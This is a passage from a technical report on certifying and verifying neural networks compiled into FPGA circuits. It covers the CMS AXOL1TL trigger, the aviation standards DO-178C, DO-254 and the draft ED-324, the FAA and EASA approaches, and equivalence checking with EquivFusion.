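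FINN can also replace several steps at the end of a layer with a threshold unit. Suppose a layer multiplies each whole-number sum by 0.3, subtracts 0.25, sets negative results to zero, and rounds to a whole number no higher than 3. The output can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it never falls as the sum rises, so the circuit needs only three thresholds, at sums of 3, 6 and 10. The output is the number of thresholds the sum has reached. A sum of 7 has reached two, so the output is 2. The original steps give the same answer, since 7 × 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.85, which rounds to 2.

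The threshold unit is exact and easy to check, but a reader can't recover the original scale and offset from it, because other values, such as multiplying by 0.29 and subtracting 0.2, give the same thresholds. The scaling, activation and rounding steps, which were separate in the trained model, have become a short list of whole numbers.

*SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025) presents a range analysis that FINN can use to decide how wide its accumulators must be. The analysis calculates the lowest and highest value that each sum can reach, given the trained weights and the permitted inputs. For the lowest value, it combines every positive weight with the smallest input and every negative weight with the largest, and it does the opposite for the highest. In the three-input neuron, the sum 2*a* − *b* + *c* is lowest at −1, when only *b* is on, and highest at 3, when *a* and *c* are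 on and *b* is off. A signed three-bit number covers −4 to 3, so a three-bit accumulator can't overflow. With the weights 3, −1 and 1, the sum can reach 4 and needs a fourth bit, even though the neuron's output is the same as before for every input.

Umuroglu and colleagues developed the analysis to save hardware. The analysis and the simplifications it made possible reduced the number of LUTs by 17 percent on average, multiplier blocks by 66 percent and accumulator widths by 22 percent. It could be just as valuable for safety, because its bounds hold for every permitted input. Engineers could use it to rule out overflow in a network far too large to test completely. The bounds are sometimes wider than necessary, since the analysis can treat related quantities as independent, but this only adds some hardware. Proving that no sum overflows does not prove that the network gives the right answer.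 Because the widths depend on the weights, retraining can change the circuit's structure as well as its contents.

### AXOL1TL in the CMS trigger

AXOL1TL has helped to select collisions at CMS since 2024 as part of a filter called the Level-1 trigger. The trigger is not a safety system, and its mistakes hurt nobody, but Vami (2026) notes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that "An event rejected online can never be recovered". Physicists therefore have to trust a compiled network before they can look at most of the data it filters.

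The trigger has around 100 FPGAs and keeps 100,000 collisions a second, or one in 400, according to Summers in *Realtime Anomaly Detection with the CMS Level-1 Global Trigger Test Crate*. AXOL1TL gets 50 nanoseconds, or two clock ticks, of the trigger's 4 microseconds. It uses 4.3 percent of the LUTs on one Xilinx Virtex-7 chip. A second network, CICADA, examines energy deposits at an earlier stage, before other circuits reconstruct any particles. It has 4,112 learned numbers, almost twice as many as AXOL1TL, but uses more than four times as many LUTs, plus 764 multiplier blocks. It takes 81.25 nanoseconds.

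The two networks work alongside 141 conventional selection rules, and a collision passes if any rule or network selects it. An error in AXOL1TL therefore can't discard a collision that a conventional rule has selected. In 2024, the two networks selected more than four billion collisions, almost 740 million of which would otherwise have been lost.

Before AXOL1TL went into service, CMS physicists tested the circuit by running inputs from real and simulated collisions through a software emulator based on the generated C++. They then simulated the HDL source with the same inputs, and Zipper reports that the decisions agreed perfectly. Simulating the HDL source directly can reveal errors that other checks miss. In Johnson's work with hls4ml, the HDL source sometimes gave wrong values even though the C++ simulation and the HLS tool's own comparison of C++ and HDL had produced the expected ones.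 Equivalence checking would cover every permitted input, not only those that engineers try in simulation.

In 2023, the physicists also installed AXOL1TL in a test crate, a copy of the trigger hardware that receives live data but does not affect which collisions CMS keeps. The hardware and the emulator disagreed on about 1 percent of decisions, mostly for collisions with scores close to the threshold. Zipper thinks rounding was the most likely cause. Stopping there is reasonable for a physics experiment, because collisions just above the threshold are hardly more interesting than those just below it. A nuclear regulator would probably want a confirmed explanation, since the NRC asks designers to account for any difference between test results. Comparing decisions is also a weaker test than comparing scores, because a wrong score can still fall on the same side of the threshold and give the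 same decision.

These comparisons deal with implementation opacity. To check whether the network had learned something sensible, the physicists examined what it selected. For collisions that produced pairs of muons, they calculated the mass of the particle each pair could have come from. Peaks appeared at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, and AXOL1TL favoured the rarer Z more strongly. Nobody had trained the network to identify either particle, so the peaks are good evidence that its scores reflect real physics, but they are much weaker evidence about what it misses. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both networks tend to select collisions with many particles and high energies, which the conventional rules usually keep anyway.

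The scores can also drift when the accelerator or the detector changes, because the training data came from particular conditions. CMS monitors how many collisions per second each network selects, sets the thresholds to control that rate, and retrains the networks from time to time. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that a fifth version of AXOL1TL added a trained stage and a new way of calculating the score in 2025, and that a sixth is in development. Each new version requires a new circuit with its own checks.

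## Certification: aviation's draft standard, its first test case, and vehicle and industrial rules

Physicists at CMS can decide among themselves when a new version of AXOL1TL is good enough to run, but an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority, usually by following industry standards that the authority accepts. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware, including FPGAs. Both assume that people design the function. In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. SAE will publish it as ARP6983, and EUROCAE will publish the same standard as ED-324.

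### What DO-178C and DO-254 require

Under DO-178C, developers work down from the needs of the aircraft to executable code in steps small enough for a reviewer to follow. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when cabin pressure falls too low. A high-level requirement might be to raise the warning within one second of the pressure falling below 697 hectopascals, the normal air pressure at about 10,000 feet. A low-level requirement, which a programmer can turn into code without further information, might be to raise it after five consecutive readings below that value, taken at ten readings a second. The programmer then writes the source code. At each step, developers check the new requirements or code against the level above and record which parts correspond.

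The amount of work depends on the design assurance level. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) lists eleven development and verification objectives for level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety. Developers must write high-level requirements, test the executable code against them with normal and abnormal inputs, and show that the tests cover every requirement. Low-level requirements, source code review and measurement of how much code the tests exercised are required only from level C up, so readable source matters much less for approval at level D than at higher levels.

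DO-254 applies similar reasoning to hardware. According to *Functional Safety for DO-254*, a summary by Siemens, which sells verification tools, engineers trace every FPGA function from the system requirements through implementation to the tests. They simulate the HDL source, verify the design again as a netlist and test the physical device. Hardware can also wear out or have bits flip by accident, so engineers add protection such as triplicated circuits and error-correcting codes.

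The choice of platform therefore decides which standard applies. A neural network that runs as software on a processor comes under DO-178C, while the same network compiled into an FPGA comes under DO-254, even though its function and errors are the same.

### The Statement of Concerns

The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), examines whether the existing standards suit machine learning. The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sums up the mismatch as three differences between machine learning and conventional engineering. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge in the form of requirements and models. People can't directly understand the complex design of a trained model, whereas they design conventional software and hardware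 for other people to understand and audit. Finally, a machine produces the trained model's low-level design, which doesn't trace to functional requirements as conventional source code does.

The runway-sign detector that Dmitriev and colleagues built illustrates the third contrast. It must recognise a sign whose image is between 10 and 30 pixels high. A hand-written program would probably contain the numbers 10 and 30, where a reviewer could find them, but the trained network contains neither. Its ability to handle signs of that size comes from the sizes of the signs in its training images. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat the training images as part of the requirements and have people review them for accuracy and consistency. An auditor can inspect these images, but even suitable images don't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from them.

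A compiled network also has implementation opacity, but the committee's contrasts concern only learned opacity. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also addresses only learned opacity. It says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations don't readily extend to AI.

### Why one test can cover a whole network

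From level C upwards, developers must measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and its speed is below 30 knots, unlock the doors", level A requires at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

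Such measurements reveal almost nothing about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. ReLU's two-way decision adds little in software, because the same line of code runs for every neuron, and a single input covers both outcomes if it gives one neuron a positive sum and another a negative sum.

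Coverage is slightly more demanding for a compiled network, because each neuron has its own circuit and may have its own comparison in the HDL source. But each pattern of active and inactive neurons gives the network a different linear formula. If all 128 hidden neurons in Wu's jet classifier use ReLU, there are up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Only some of them can occur with real inputs, but full coverage of the individual neurons still provides very little information about those patterns.

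Coverage also can't detect missing requirements, insufficient data or unintended behaviour in a network, according to Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. When programmers forget a case, the code usually has no branch for it, but a trained network produces an output for any input, including those nobody considered.

Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that tests drive to high values. Dmitriev and colleagues consider these measures unready because nobody has established which measure would justify which assurance level. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead proposes measuring coverage of the network's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work. Applicants would evaluate performance on every pair of values of the parameters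 that describe this domain.

Suppose five parameters, such as lighting, weather, distance, viewing angle and type of sign, each take four values. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values from different parameters. In practice, developers would need many images of each combination they test. Covering every pair is a sensible replacement because it compares the tests with real-world conditions instead of with the code, but somebody has to think of the parameters. If reflections from wet paint confuse the detector and nobody listed wet paint, the tests can cover every pair and still miss the problem.

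### What the draft ED-324 covers

The draft gives developers a new unit to assess, the machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need, in hardware, software or both. For a runway-sign detector, the constituent would include the network and the step that shrinks the camera image. A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware or be only part of one.

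Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to implementation and back up through testing. The draft joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers set requirements for the model, collect and check data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the verified model on its target hardware, verify it again and integrate it into the aircraft system. Verifying the model at the end of the first V lets developers find problems in it before the hardware is available.

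For a compiled network like AXOL1TL, the quantised model would be at the middle peak of the W. The second V covers everything that hls4ml, the HLS tool, synthesis and place-and-route do to the model. EASA's concept paper, which uses the same W, explicitly counts synthesis and place-and-route as part of implementing a model.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known correct answers, and only models that stop learning before they go into service. It will also be limited to level C and below. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment first, and they can't use the standard if a failure of the constituent would be serious enough for level A or B. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed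 on how to treat the two highest levels.

ED-324 leaves DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged. Once developers have a verified model, they implement it under one of these standards. This solves part of the tracing problem for a compiled network, because the HDL source can be traced to the trained model, though not to a functional requirement such as "detect aircraft". ED-324 would fill the gap between the requirement and the weights with evidence about the model's data, training and performance, which the committee calls learning assurance.

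At level C, however, developers would presumably also have to show structural coverage of the implementation, a measure with the weaknesses described above. Measuring coverage of a compiled network's HDL source may still help engineers find unused logic that a tool has inserted.

### Is a compiled network hardware or software?

The August 2025 presentation is ambiguous on this point. Its definition of a constituent allows models "implemented in hardware and/or in software", and one diagram shows a hardware item containing a trained model. But a later slide on safety states that "once deployed, an ML model is software", and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide lists sensors, graphics processors, memory devices and data links under "random hardware". Engineers estimate how often to expect random hardware failures, which are physical faults that occur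 unpredictably. They try to prevent or remove design errors, which are systematic, meaning that they produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur.

These statements fit a network that runs on a graphics processor, where the network is a program that can contain design errors and the processor is a purchased part that can break. A compiled network is harder to separate into software and hardware, because the FPGA's configuration is the model. There are three ways to classify it, and each requires different evidence.

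If the compiled network counts as software, developers rightly look for design errors in it. But DO-178C describes source code and executable object code for a processor, and a bitstream is neither, so developers would have to invent equivalents for most of the later objectives.

If the chip counts as supporting hardware, developers only calculate how often it will fail. This would be a serious mistake. If the HLS tool makes an accumulator one bit too narrow, large sums overflow, and every copy of the chip gives the same wrong answer for the same input. A failure-rate calculation would not include this error, and tests of the trained model would not reveal it because the error is not in the model.

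The most sensible reading is that a compiled network counts as a hardware item under DO-254, which means developers have to check the circuit for design errors and also consider physical faults. This reading agrees with the committee's definition and diagram, and with EASA's concept paper, which states that existing European guidance on airborne hardware covers FPGAs. EASA wants new guidance for graphics processors because programs running on them can interfere with each other in very complex ways and their timing may vary. On this one point, a compiled network is easier to certify than the same network on a graphics processor.

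The slide's wording may be only a loose summary. It describes the seventh draft, which was still open to change, and its list of supporting hardware does not mention FPGAs. Even so, the final text would be clearer if it separated the blank chip, which can fail at random, from the circuit that engineers load into it.

The effects of physical faults are also harder to work out in a compiled network. In an FPGA with static memory, a stray change to one configuration bit alters the circuit until the device reloads its configuration. If such a change turned the lookup table for the two-out-of-three vote from E8 to E9, the system would act when no sensor reported danger. An engineer can see that from the truth table. In a compiled network, the same kind of change might alter one bit of a partial sum, and engineers would have to simulate it on many inputs to learn whether it matters.

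Calling a model either correct or incorrect is also a problem because a correct model can still make errors. The runway-sign detector only had to find 95 percent of signs, so it could miss one in twenty and still be correct. The committee accepts this in its presentation, equating safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds. The system's safety assessment then has to include the expected misses, and in its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to pass the measured performance back to that assessment.

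### Judging the model after integration

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that developers have to verify how faithfully an implementation reproduces the trained model after integrating the software and hardware. They can't do this by checking individual pieces, mainly because a constituent can extend over several pieces, each with its own requirements and tests.

A detector might raise an alarm when its score reaches 0.50, with a processor preparing the image and an FPGA running the network. The requirements allow rounding in each part to shift the final score by up to 0.015. If the trained model scores an image at 0.52 and rounding in both parts lowers the score by the full amount, the finished system gives 0.49 and raises no alarm, although each part has passed its own test. Mismatched interfaces can cause larger errors. If one part sends colours in the order red, green, blue and the other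 expects blue, green, red, both can meet their own specifications while the network receives an image with red and blue swapped.

The tests of AXOL1TL at CERN support this view, since disagreements with the emulator appeared only on the physical hardware.

EASA's concept paper sets out how developers should turn a trained model into a finished system. Before implementation, they decide how far the implemented model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. They identify every transformation made after training and check its effect. Freezing the weights and removing parts used only in training should change nothing. Moving to fixed-point numbers is acceptable if the results stay within the tolerance. If an optimisation affects behaviour or performance, developers have to return to the learning stage and verify the altered model as they did the original. Quantising a network during training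 avoids much of this work, because developers have already evaluated it with the coarser numbers.

After implementation, developers list the properties that implementation should have preserved and verify that it did. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods such as formal proof. Developers also repeat the performance test on the same data, examine the effects of small disturbances such as sensor noise, and test under adverse conditions such as fog. Finally, they test the constituent against its requirements on the target platform, and again inside its subsystem with real interfaces to the sensors.

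The rule that fidelity can only be judged after integration is probably too strict for some compiled networks. If a single FPGA contains both the network and its data processing, engineers can compare the HDL source with the quantised model before they have any hardware, and could in principle prove that the two agree. They would still have to test the finished device, because the proof would not cover the sensor connections or anything that goes wrong in later steps.

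### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The first test of these ideas with the FAA was a deliberately modest function developed by Collins Aerospace, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude for a flight. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them.

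The FAA handled the application through an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to meet the regulations when existing guidance doesn't cover a technology. Collins began with a white paper describing the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. Collins can use the method under several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

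An industry speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* said that Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year to test the certification process, since the capability was not new. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one component of a larger software system. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant.

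The adviser shows that an authority can accept a function whose decision rules nobody can read, but it is a highly favourable case. A conventional algorithm already exists, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like and compare the network's output with it. Networks that approximate a complete table of collision-avoidance advice have the same advantage, but a network that interprets camera images does not. Level D also does not require source reviews or structural coverage, which a network can't meaningfully satisfy. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the network as a software component, so the case did not test how the FAA would treat a generated circuit.

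### The runway-sign study

Dmitriev and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, chose a harder task. Their hypothetical system uses a camera on the aircraft to find the signs beside taxiways and runways. They consider three uses of the same network.

| Use | What happens after a detection | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic flight bag | The system reads the sign aloud to the pilot | D |
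| Safety monitor | The system warns the crew and then brakes if they do not react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | The aircraft uses the sign to find its position and steer | B or A |

The weights and the error rate could be identical in all three, but an authority expects different evidence for each because the consequences of an error differ.

The researchers found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they generated their own with a flight simulator. The final set had 500 images from four airports, in different weather and at different times of day. They used 55 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing, and added about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the network identified the class of sign and the network's outline overlapped the true one by more than half. Average precision on the combined test images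 was above 99 percent, and the requirement was 95 percent.

They then checked their method against the eleven objectives for level D and concluded that it could meet all of them. This is mostly convincing, particularly because every requirement has at least one group of test images.

The performance figure calls for more caution because it does not count false alarms. The researchers define precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which most specialists call recall. A network that found every real sign and also reported several that weren't there would score 100 percent. A separate set of abnormal images, some without any signs, partly makes up for this. False alarms would do little harm in the flight bag but could make the safety monitor brake for no reason.

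The researchers also examined failures on the test images, corrected the causes and retrained until the results were good enough. The most common causes were too few training images of a particular condition and errors in the labelled positions of signs. Correcting such faults makes sense, but once test results have guided training, the same images are no longer a fully independent test.

The test set is also small. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. About 200 images could support a rate below 1.5 percent at best. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 images without a failure.

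All the tests ran on a PC. The study leaves out the two objectives for loading the program onto the aircraft's computer and checking that it works there, because the researchers consider these the same as in conventional practice. That is a fair simplification for level D software. The researchers also believe that the same approach would satisfy DO-254, but for a compiled network it would leave out most of the steps in which the circuit could come to differ from the model.

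Dmitriev and colleagues find that low-level requirements and structural coverage become obstacles at level C and above. They suggest several ways around them. One is to add a second component of a different design, so that the network itself needs only level D. Another is a monitor that records the normal range of each neuron's output during testing and raises a warning when an output falls outside that range in flight. An FPGA could run such a monitor beside the network without slowing it, but designers would have to preserve the neuron outputs as identifiable signals when the tools optimise the circuit.

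### An argument for level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines what a safety argument at the highest assurance level could look like. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. In the paper's hypothetical system, cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer.

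The method is based on three overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to detailed process standards. Intent means the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

Engineers can argue the correctness of a compiled network in two separate parts, first that the model meets its specification and then that the circuit matches the model. Innocuity is much harder, because reviewers can't establish it by reading the source as they did at Wolf Creek. Engineers would have to use something outside the network to limit the harm, such as another system that rejects implausible outputs. Paul and colleagues do include a requirement on the flight management system that receives the network's estimates.

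### The FAA and EASA

The two authorities agree on most of the technical problems but disagree about where to start. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, beginning with lower-risk ones. Its roadmap starts with existing regulations, which require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. The agency adds new methods only where the old ones prove inadequate. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in service.

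According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of each model and to show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

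EASA prefers to have general guidance and standards in place before it approves applications. The European Union's AI Act requires EASA to write rules for AI in aviation, and it would like ED-324 to be ready in time to support them. EASA also has a technical reason, which it gives in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities: a model's behaviour, it argues, can't be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it (EASA, 2026). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, EASA will accept only applications whose machine learning constituents contain no items at levels A or B.

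The FAA's emphasis seems better suited to finding implementation errors in compiled networks, because a test of the finished chip can reveal a fault from any of the tools, including one nobody thought to look for. But an investigator who later wants to know why the network misread a sign will need the training data, the archived model and the record of each transformation, and only a process like EASA's ensures that developers keep them.

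Both approaches are still in development. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with publication due on 31 December. Companion reports with supporting information and worked examples were due in mid-2027.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August on a Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present.

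### Vehicles and industrial machinery

IEC 61508 is the main standard for electronic safety systems outside aviation, and many industries base their own standards on it. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. Part 2 covers hardware and part 3 covers software. The 2010 edition puts FPGA design under hardware, but many of the techniques it recommends for FPGAs, such as coding guidelines, code inspection and simulation of the HDL source, closely resemble good software practice.

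Part 3 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. Because this advice concerns only one use of AI and appears among the software techniques, a developer could argue that it does not apply to a compiled network. An assessor would have good reason to reject that argument, because moving a network from a processor to an FPGA doesn't make its answers any more reliable.

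ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also has separate parts for hardware and software. The 2018 edition added a part on semiconductors, including programmable logic. The software part recommends the same kinds of structural coverage as DO-178C, and these are as uninformative for a network in a car as for one in an aircraft.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for vehicles that use AI. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. These categories suit a compiled network better than classifying it as either hardware or software. If the network overlooks a pedestrian although the circuit implements the model correctly, the output is insufficient. An accumulator that a tool made too narrow is a systematic error, and a configuration bit flipped by radiation is a random hardware error. Developers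 can look for each with different methods, wherever the network runs.

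## Checking that the circuit matches the trained model: EquivFusion

EASA expects developers to need methods such as formal proof to show that a circuit still matches its trained model. One such method is equivalence checking, in which a program proves that two designs give the same output for every permitted input. Testing covers only samples, such as the collisions that physicists tried on AXOL1TL's circuit. With such a proof, engineers can know what a netlist computes without reading it.

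### How a solver proves that two designs are equal

An equivalence checker first joins the two designs into one circuit, called a miter. Both designs receive the same inputs, and a comparison at the end gives 1 if their outputs differ in any bit and 0 if they agree. At this stage the inputs are symbols, like *x* in algebra, that stand for any value the design permits.

The checker then turns the miter into a Boolean formula that is true whenever the outputs differ, and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Any values it finds form a counterexample, an input on which the designs disagree, and engineers can replay it in simulation to look for the cause. If the solver proves that there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable and the designs are equivalent.

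The three-input neuron from the chapter on hls4ml is small enough to check by hand. It outputs 1 when 2*a* − *b* + *c* is at least 1, and the proposed circuit is *a* OR (*c* AND NOT *b*). If *a* is 1, the circuit outputs 1 whatever the other inputs are, and so does the neuron, because the sum is at least 2 − 1 = 1. If *a* is 0, the sum is *c* − *b*, which reaches 1 only when *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the circuit outputs 1 under the same condition. The neuron and the circuit therefore agree on every input, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

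That argument needed two cases instead of the eight rows of the truth table. SAT solvers save work in a similar way, by fixing one value, following its consequences and ruling out many inputs at once. If a faulty tool dropped the NOT *b* and built *a* OR *c*, the solver would return *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 1, for which the neuron outputs 0 and the faulty circuit outputs 1.

The outputs of a circuit with registers also depend on earlier clock ticks, so the checker makes one copy of the logic for each tick and connects the register outputs of each copy to the next. The result has no registers, so the solver can treat it like any other formula. However, the proof covers only as many ticks as there are copies.

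### What EquivFusion proved

*EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an open-source checker that accepts designs in several forms, including C++, HDL source, gate-level netlists and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. It translates the two designs being compared into a common representation, matches their inputs and outputs by name and type, builds the miter and runs one of three solvers. Commercial tools already compare C++ with HDL source, or HDL source with a netlist. EquivFusion can compare the PyTorch description directly with the netlist, without checking the generated code in between.

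EquivFusion's neural network example is a dot product, the main operation in every neuron. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the results. Here each list holds two signed 8-bit numbers, for a total of 32 input bits. The PyTorch version is a single call to a library function. For the hardware version, the researchers wrote Verilog by hand and synthesised it into a netlist of simple gates, about 860 of them going by the netlist's numbering. A reader can see the multiplication in the Verilog, but the netlist contains only lines such as the one for NAND gate 0854, which joins two input bits to a numbered wire.

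With 8-bit outputs, the solvers proved the circuit and the PyTorch version equal in two to three seconds. Zhu and colleagues then widened both outputs to 32 bits, and the solvers found a counterexample in less than a tenth of a second. They trace the mismatch to sign extension, which copies a number's sign bit into the new positions so that the number gets wider but keeps its value. The circuit widened its intermediate results in a way that the PyTorch version did not.

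Adding 100 and 50 shows how such a mismatch can arise. The sum is 150 in 32-bit arithmetic, but signed 8-bit numbers stop at 127, so in 8-bit arithmetic it wraps round to 150 − 256 = −106. A design that widens the numbers to 32 bits before adding them outputs 150, while one that adds them first and then widens the result outputs −106. If both designs have 8-bit outputs, the difference disappears, because both output the same lowest eight bits, 10010110, which represent −106.

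The 8-bit proof therefore covers inputs for which both versions are wrong by ordinary arithmetic. For example, the dot product of (10, 5) and (10, 10) is 150, but both versions give −106. The solver did not flag this because it only checked whether the two versions differed. For the same reason, in the 32-bit case it could show that the designs disagreed but not which one the engineers had intended.

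### Why testing every input is rarely possible

Engineers could have tested the dot product on every possible input, so the only advantage of a proof there is convenience. There are 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and testing them all would take just over four seconds at a billion tests a second.

Another of Zhu and colleagues' examples is a circuit that sorts eight 8-bit numbers, which has 64 input bits. At the same rate, testing all 2⁶⁴ inputs would take about 585 years. The solvers took 46 to 56 seconds to prove that the circuit matched a C++ program, even though the program compares numbers one pair after another and the circuit compares several pairs at once. When the researchers reversed the sorting order in the program, the solvers found a counterexample almost immediately.

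AXOL1TL has 456 input bits, far too many to test every combination, though the time a proof takes depends less on the number of input bits than on the structure of the two designs. Zhu and colleagues also proved that two versions of a 64-element dot product, with 2,048 input bits, were equal, and they caught a faulty version that cut each product down to 16 bits. But the two equal versions were both high-level descriptions of the same calculation, which is easier to check than a match with a netlist.

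None of these examples is a complete neural network. Solvers often struggle with large multipliers, and these results don't show how long a circuit like AXOL1TL's, with 2,136 weights, would take to check. The fixed weights in a compiled network might help, because multiplying by a known number is usually easier for a solver than multiplying two unknown ones. Proving one layer at a time and chaining the results might also help, provided engineers can still find the boundaries between layers in the netlist. *RTLREX* (2026), which recovers readable source from netlists, combines smaller proofs in this way when a direct check is inconclusive.

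Instruction-driven accelerators need fewer proofs because they repeat the same hardware many times. *TensorLift* (2026) describes a proof for the multiply-and-add unit of Gemmini, an open accelerator built as a grid of identical units. A solver confirmed in about 25 milliseconds that a high-level description of the unit agrees with its bit-level model for all 2⁶⁰ inputs, and the same proof covers every unit in the grid. In a compiled network, each neuron has its own weights and therefore its own circuit, which needs a separate proof. Even for Gemmini, the proofs covered only the basic operations, and the researchers tested more complex ones, such as convolution, without proving them correct.

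EquivFusion handles whole numbers but not floating-point numbers, and it requires program loops to have a fixed length. Neither limit rules out checking a quantised network. Its checks end at the netlist, so engineers still need other checks for place-and-route, the bitstream and signal timing.

### Four grades of evidence

Developers who say that a circuit matches its model may have any of four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

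| Evidence | What it covers | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Close numerical agreement on samples | The inputs tried | A small error on every input |
| Bit-exact agreement on a test set | The inputs tried | A wrong output for some other input |
| Equivalence proof | Every permitted input to one design | A fault in the checker or in a later step |
| Compiler proved correct | Every design it compiles | A fault in a step outside the proof |

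*Design and Implementation of BNN-Based Object Detection on FPGA* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an object detector built from hand-written Verilog. Most of its weights are single bits that stand for +1 or −1. The evidence that the circuit matches the trained model is of the weakest kind, a simulation on one image of 320 by 320 pixels. The circuit's 7,500 final outputs had a correlation of 0.999964 with the model's and an average error of about 0.02. In the first two layers, about 98.8 percent of the outputs were within one step of the model's on a scale from 0 to 255, and the worst was six steps away.

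These figures come from one image, which is too little evidence for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the circuit's arithmetic and stored weights are correct. The figures do rule out gross mistakes, such as loading the weights in the wrong order. But correlation ignores scale, so a circuit that doubled every output would still score 1, and the problem would show only in the average error. A tolerance also makes small faults hard to recognise, because a wrong last bit looks the same as ordinary rounding.

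Bit-exact comparison removes that ambiguity. If the reference model does its arithmetic exactly as the circuit should, any difference is an error. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) reports such a comparison for a circuit that decides whether a street image contains a crossing. In simulation, the circuit matched an integer model written in Python on all 639 test images, in both the final decision and every intermediate value. Checking the intermediate values makes the test much more sensitive, because an early error can disappear before it reaches the output. For example, if the correct value and the incorrect one are both negative, ReLU replaces either with zero.

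Even a large number of tests can miss an error if the reference shares it. Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger*, compared the outputs of a C simulation, an HDL simulation and the physical board on 100,000 particle events and found them identical. In six events, however, these outputs differed more from the trained model's than in the other events, because an accumulator had wrapped round. All three used the same accumulator width, so comparing them with one another could not have exposed the problem.

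Physicists at the Belle II experiment in Japan had a milder version of the same problem. According to *Real-time graph neural networks on FPGAs for the Belle II electromagnetic calorimeter* (2026), their C simulation and hardware agreed bit for bit, but the trained model in QKeras rounded differently. They fixed this partly by making the model always round down, as the hardware does. Changing the reference to match the circuit is sound practice if the developers then measure the accuracy of the changed model.

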